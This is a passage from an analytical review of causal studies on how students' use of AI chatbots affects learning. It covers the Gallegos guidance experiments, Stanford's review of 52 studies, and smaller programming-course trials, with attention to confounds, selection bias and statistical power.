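Practice is a more likely cause, because two of the three prompts made the assistant set questions, wait for the student's answers and correct them. A sheet of practice questions with a marking guide might have helped as much as the chatbot. The gains on open questions fit this explanation, because students had practised writing out answers. No group received the same questions without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of how students used the assistant.

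The emails may also have helped students decide what to revise. They came from the course's coordination team two days before the exam, and the prompts named specific topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the probit and logit models. Students would have had good reason to study those topics. If the exam covered them, part of the gain had nothing to do with AI.

The emails also don't match the distinction between asking for answers and asking for explanations very well. The second prompt is largely a feedback request, since students write their own answers first. The third comes close to a solution request, because it is an instruction to solve the exercise. The emails in the first experiment used an explanation request as their example, "How do I interpret the constant in a simple regression?" So the gain was smaller after emails that encouraged students to ask for an explanation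 than after emails that mostly encouraged them to practise.

Gallegos concludes that learning depends less on adopting an assistant than on guidance in using it. That is reasonable, but his two experiments can't firmly establish the contrast. The effect of encouragement plausibly lies between a loss of about 0.17 standard deviations and a gain of 0.28, and the effect of guidance between gains of 0.02 and 0.41. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The experiments also used different exams, and students may have been more willing to act on advice before the final because it mattered more for their degrees.

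Other features of the experiment probably made the guidance look weaker than it was. About 17% of the students who weren't meant to receive it said somebody had passed the advice on to them, and another 18% said they had received the emails anyway. Gallegos estimates that the guidance raised grades by about 0.39 standard deviations for students who saw it only because he assigned them to receive it.

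It is unclear whether programming students would gain as much. Econometrics students don't hand in their practice questions, so a student who gets a finished answer has little reason to stop there. Programming students usually have to hand in exactly what a chatbot can produce. If they are advised to ask for hints, they can still get the answer and finish in a minute, and the students who most need the advice may be the least likely to follow it.

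### What 52 causal studies add

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education on 10 November 2026, brings together much of the other causal evidence. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and 42 of those were about tools for students. Although the review is meant for schools, many of the studies took place at universities.

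The researchers were strict about which studies they included. Of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 were randomised trials or used another design meant to identify causes. People examined 97 of these, mostly after a language model had screened them, and accepted 32. This strictness seems justified. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier results on AI in education. All of them were positive, and the audit found serious flaws.

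Walker and colleagues conclude that AI appears more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026), who summarised the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, likewise noted that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all had caveats.

This is weaker support for the claim about purpose than it sounds, because most of the causal studies behind the conclusion randomised whether students had AI, or which tool they had, rather than what they used it for. To compare purposes, Walker and colleagues mainly had to compare studies in which students used AI for understanding with other studies in which they used it to produce work. Those studies also differ in their students, subjects, tools and tests. The reviewers acknowledge that such differences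 make it hard to tell whether the type of use explains the results.

Selection bias can affect a review like this even when every study in it is a randomised trial. Walker and colleagues cite the McGill experiment as evidence that using AI to produce work can reduce learning, because beginners who had ChatGPT write complete solutions showed little understanding of them. The experiment could compare similar students with and without ChatGPT, but those with it chose whether to ask for complete solutions. Contractor and Reyes's finding about students who had AI draft their essays has the same weakness, as the reviewers acknowledge.

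One study in the review handles selection more cleverly. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) used records of 3.2 million interactions by American students, from fifth grade to college, with the online mathematics program ALEKS. Some of its problems are text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs and are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students began spending less time on the text problems than on the graph problems when unsupervised.

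On supervised questions that tested retention, the odds of a correct answer on text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 75% of the text problems right, for example, this drop would lower that to about 69%.

This result is hard to explain by students being weak or lazy, because we would expect such students to do badly on both kinds of problem. The fall in performance on only one kind suggests that students were getting answers from chatbots and learning less from their practice. This evidence is indirect because the program didn't record whether anyone used a chatbot. It also compares getting answers with doing the work unaided, so it doesn't show that students would have learned more by asking a chatbot for explanations.

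Other researchers have randomised the content of the chatbot's replies. Among 122 high school students studied by Blasco and Charisi (2025), those whose chatbot showed its reasoning step by step performed better than those whose chatbot gave only the solution. But in a trial of 199 American college students by Cao and colleagues (2026), those who immediately received the answer with an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who received hints leading up to the answer. These trials suggest that explanations help but that making students wait for the answer isn't always useful. In both, the researchers decided what kind of reply students received, so we can learn little from them about students who choose to ask for one or the other.

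None of the studies listed in the review randomly advised students in a programming course on what to ask a chatbot for. Several came close:

- Rai and colleagues (2026) gave 90 introductory programming students the same tutor, which offered hints in the form of questions. For some students it stepped in by itself, while others had to ask. The two groups' growth in computational thinking didn't differ significantly.
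- Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students in a data science course write debugging hints. Some worked without AI, some could get AI hints at any time, and some got them only after submitting a hint of their own. AI improved the hints they wrote, but scores on the later test didn't differ significantly between the groups.
- Jain and colleagues (2026) had 20 students plan a program with feedback from AI and then write it without AI. Half of them also had to trace how their plan would run, step by step. Their plans changed, but their programs weren't significantly better.

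The first two trials varied when students got AI help, and the third varied what students did with their plans. Researchers found no significant improvement in learning or unaided programming in any of the three. But the trials were small enough to miss a gain like the one Gallegos found in Chile. For instance, a trial with 90 students in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, nearly three times that gain.

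Anand and Idan (2026) gave students guidance and found some benefit. Their 179 American undergraduates, mostly in engineering, spent three days learning about machine learning and language models, either with ChatGPT or with other resources. Some of the beginners using ChatGPT also received an outline of the concepts and a recommended order for studying them. Walker and colleagues describe the benefit of this guidance as significant in one place and marginal in another. The students were learning about a technical subject rather than writing programs, and the outline covered what to study more than how to ask questions.

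In the same trial, students who were better at prompting ChatGPT and at filtering and checking its responses learned more from it. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted how much students gained, which makes it less likely that those who learned more were just stronger students. But Anand and Idan didn't assign those skills at random, and students who have them may also be more curious or study more carefully.
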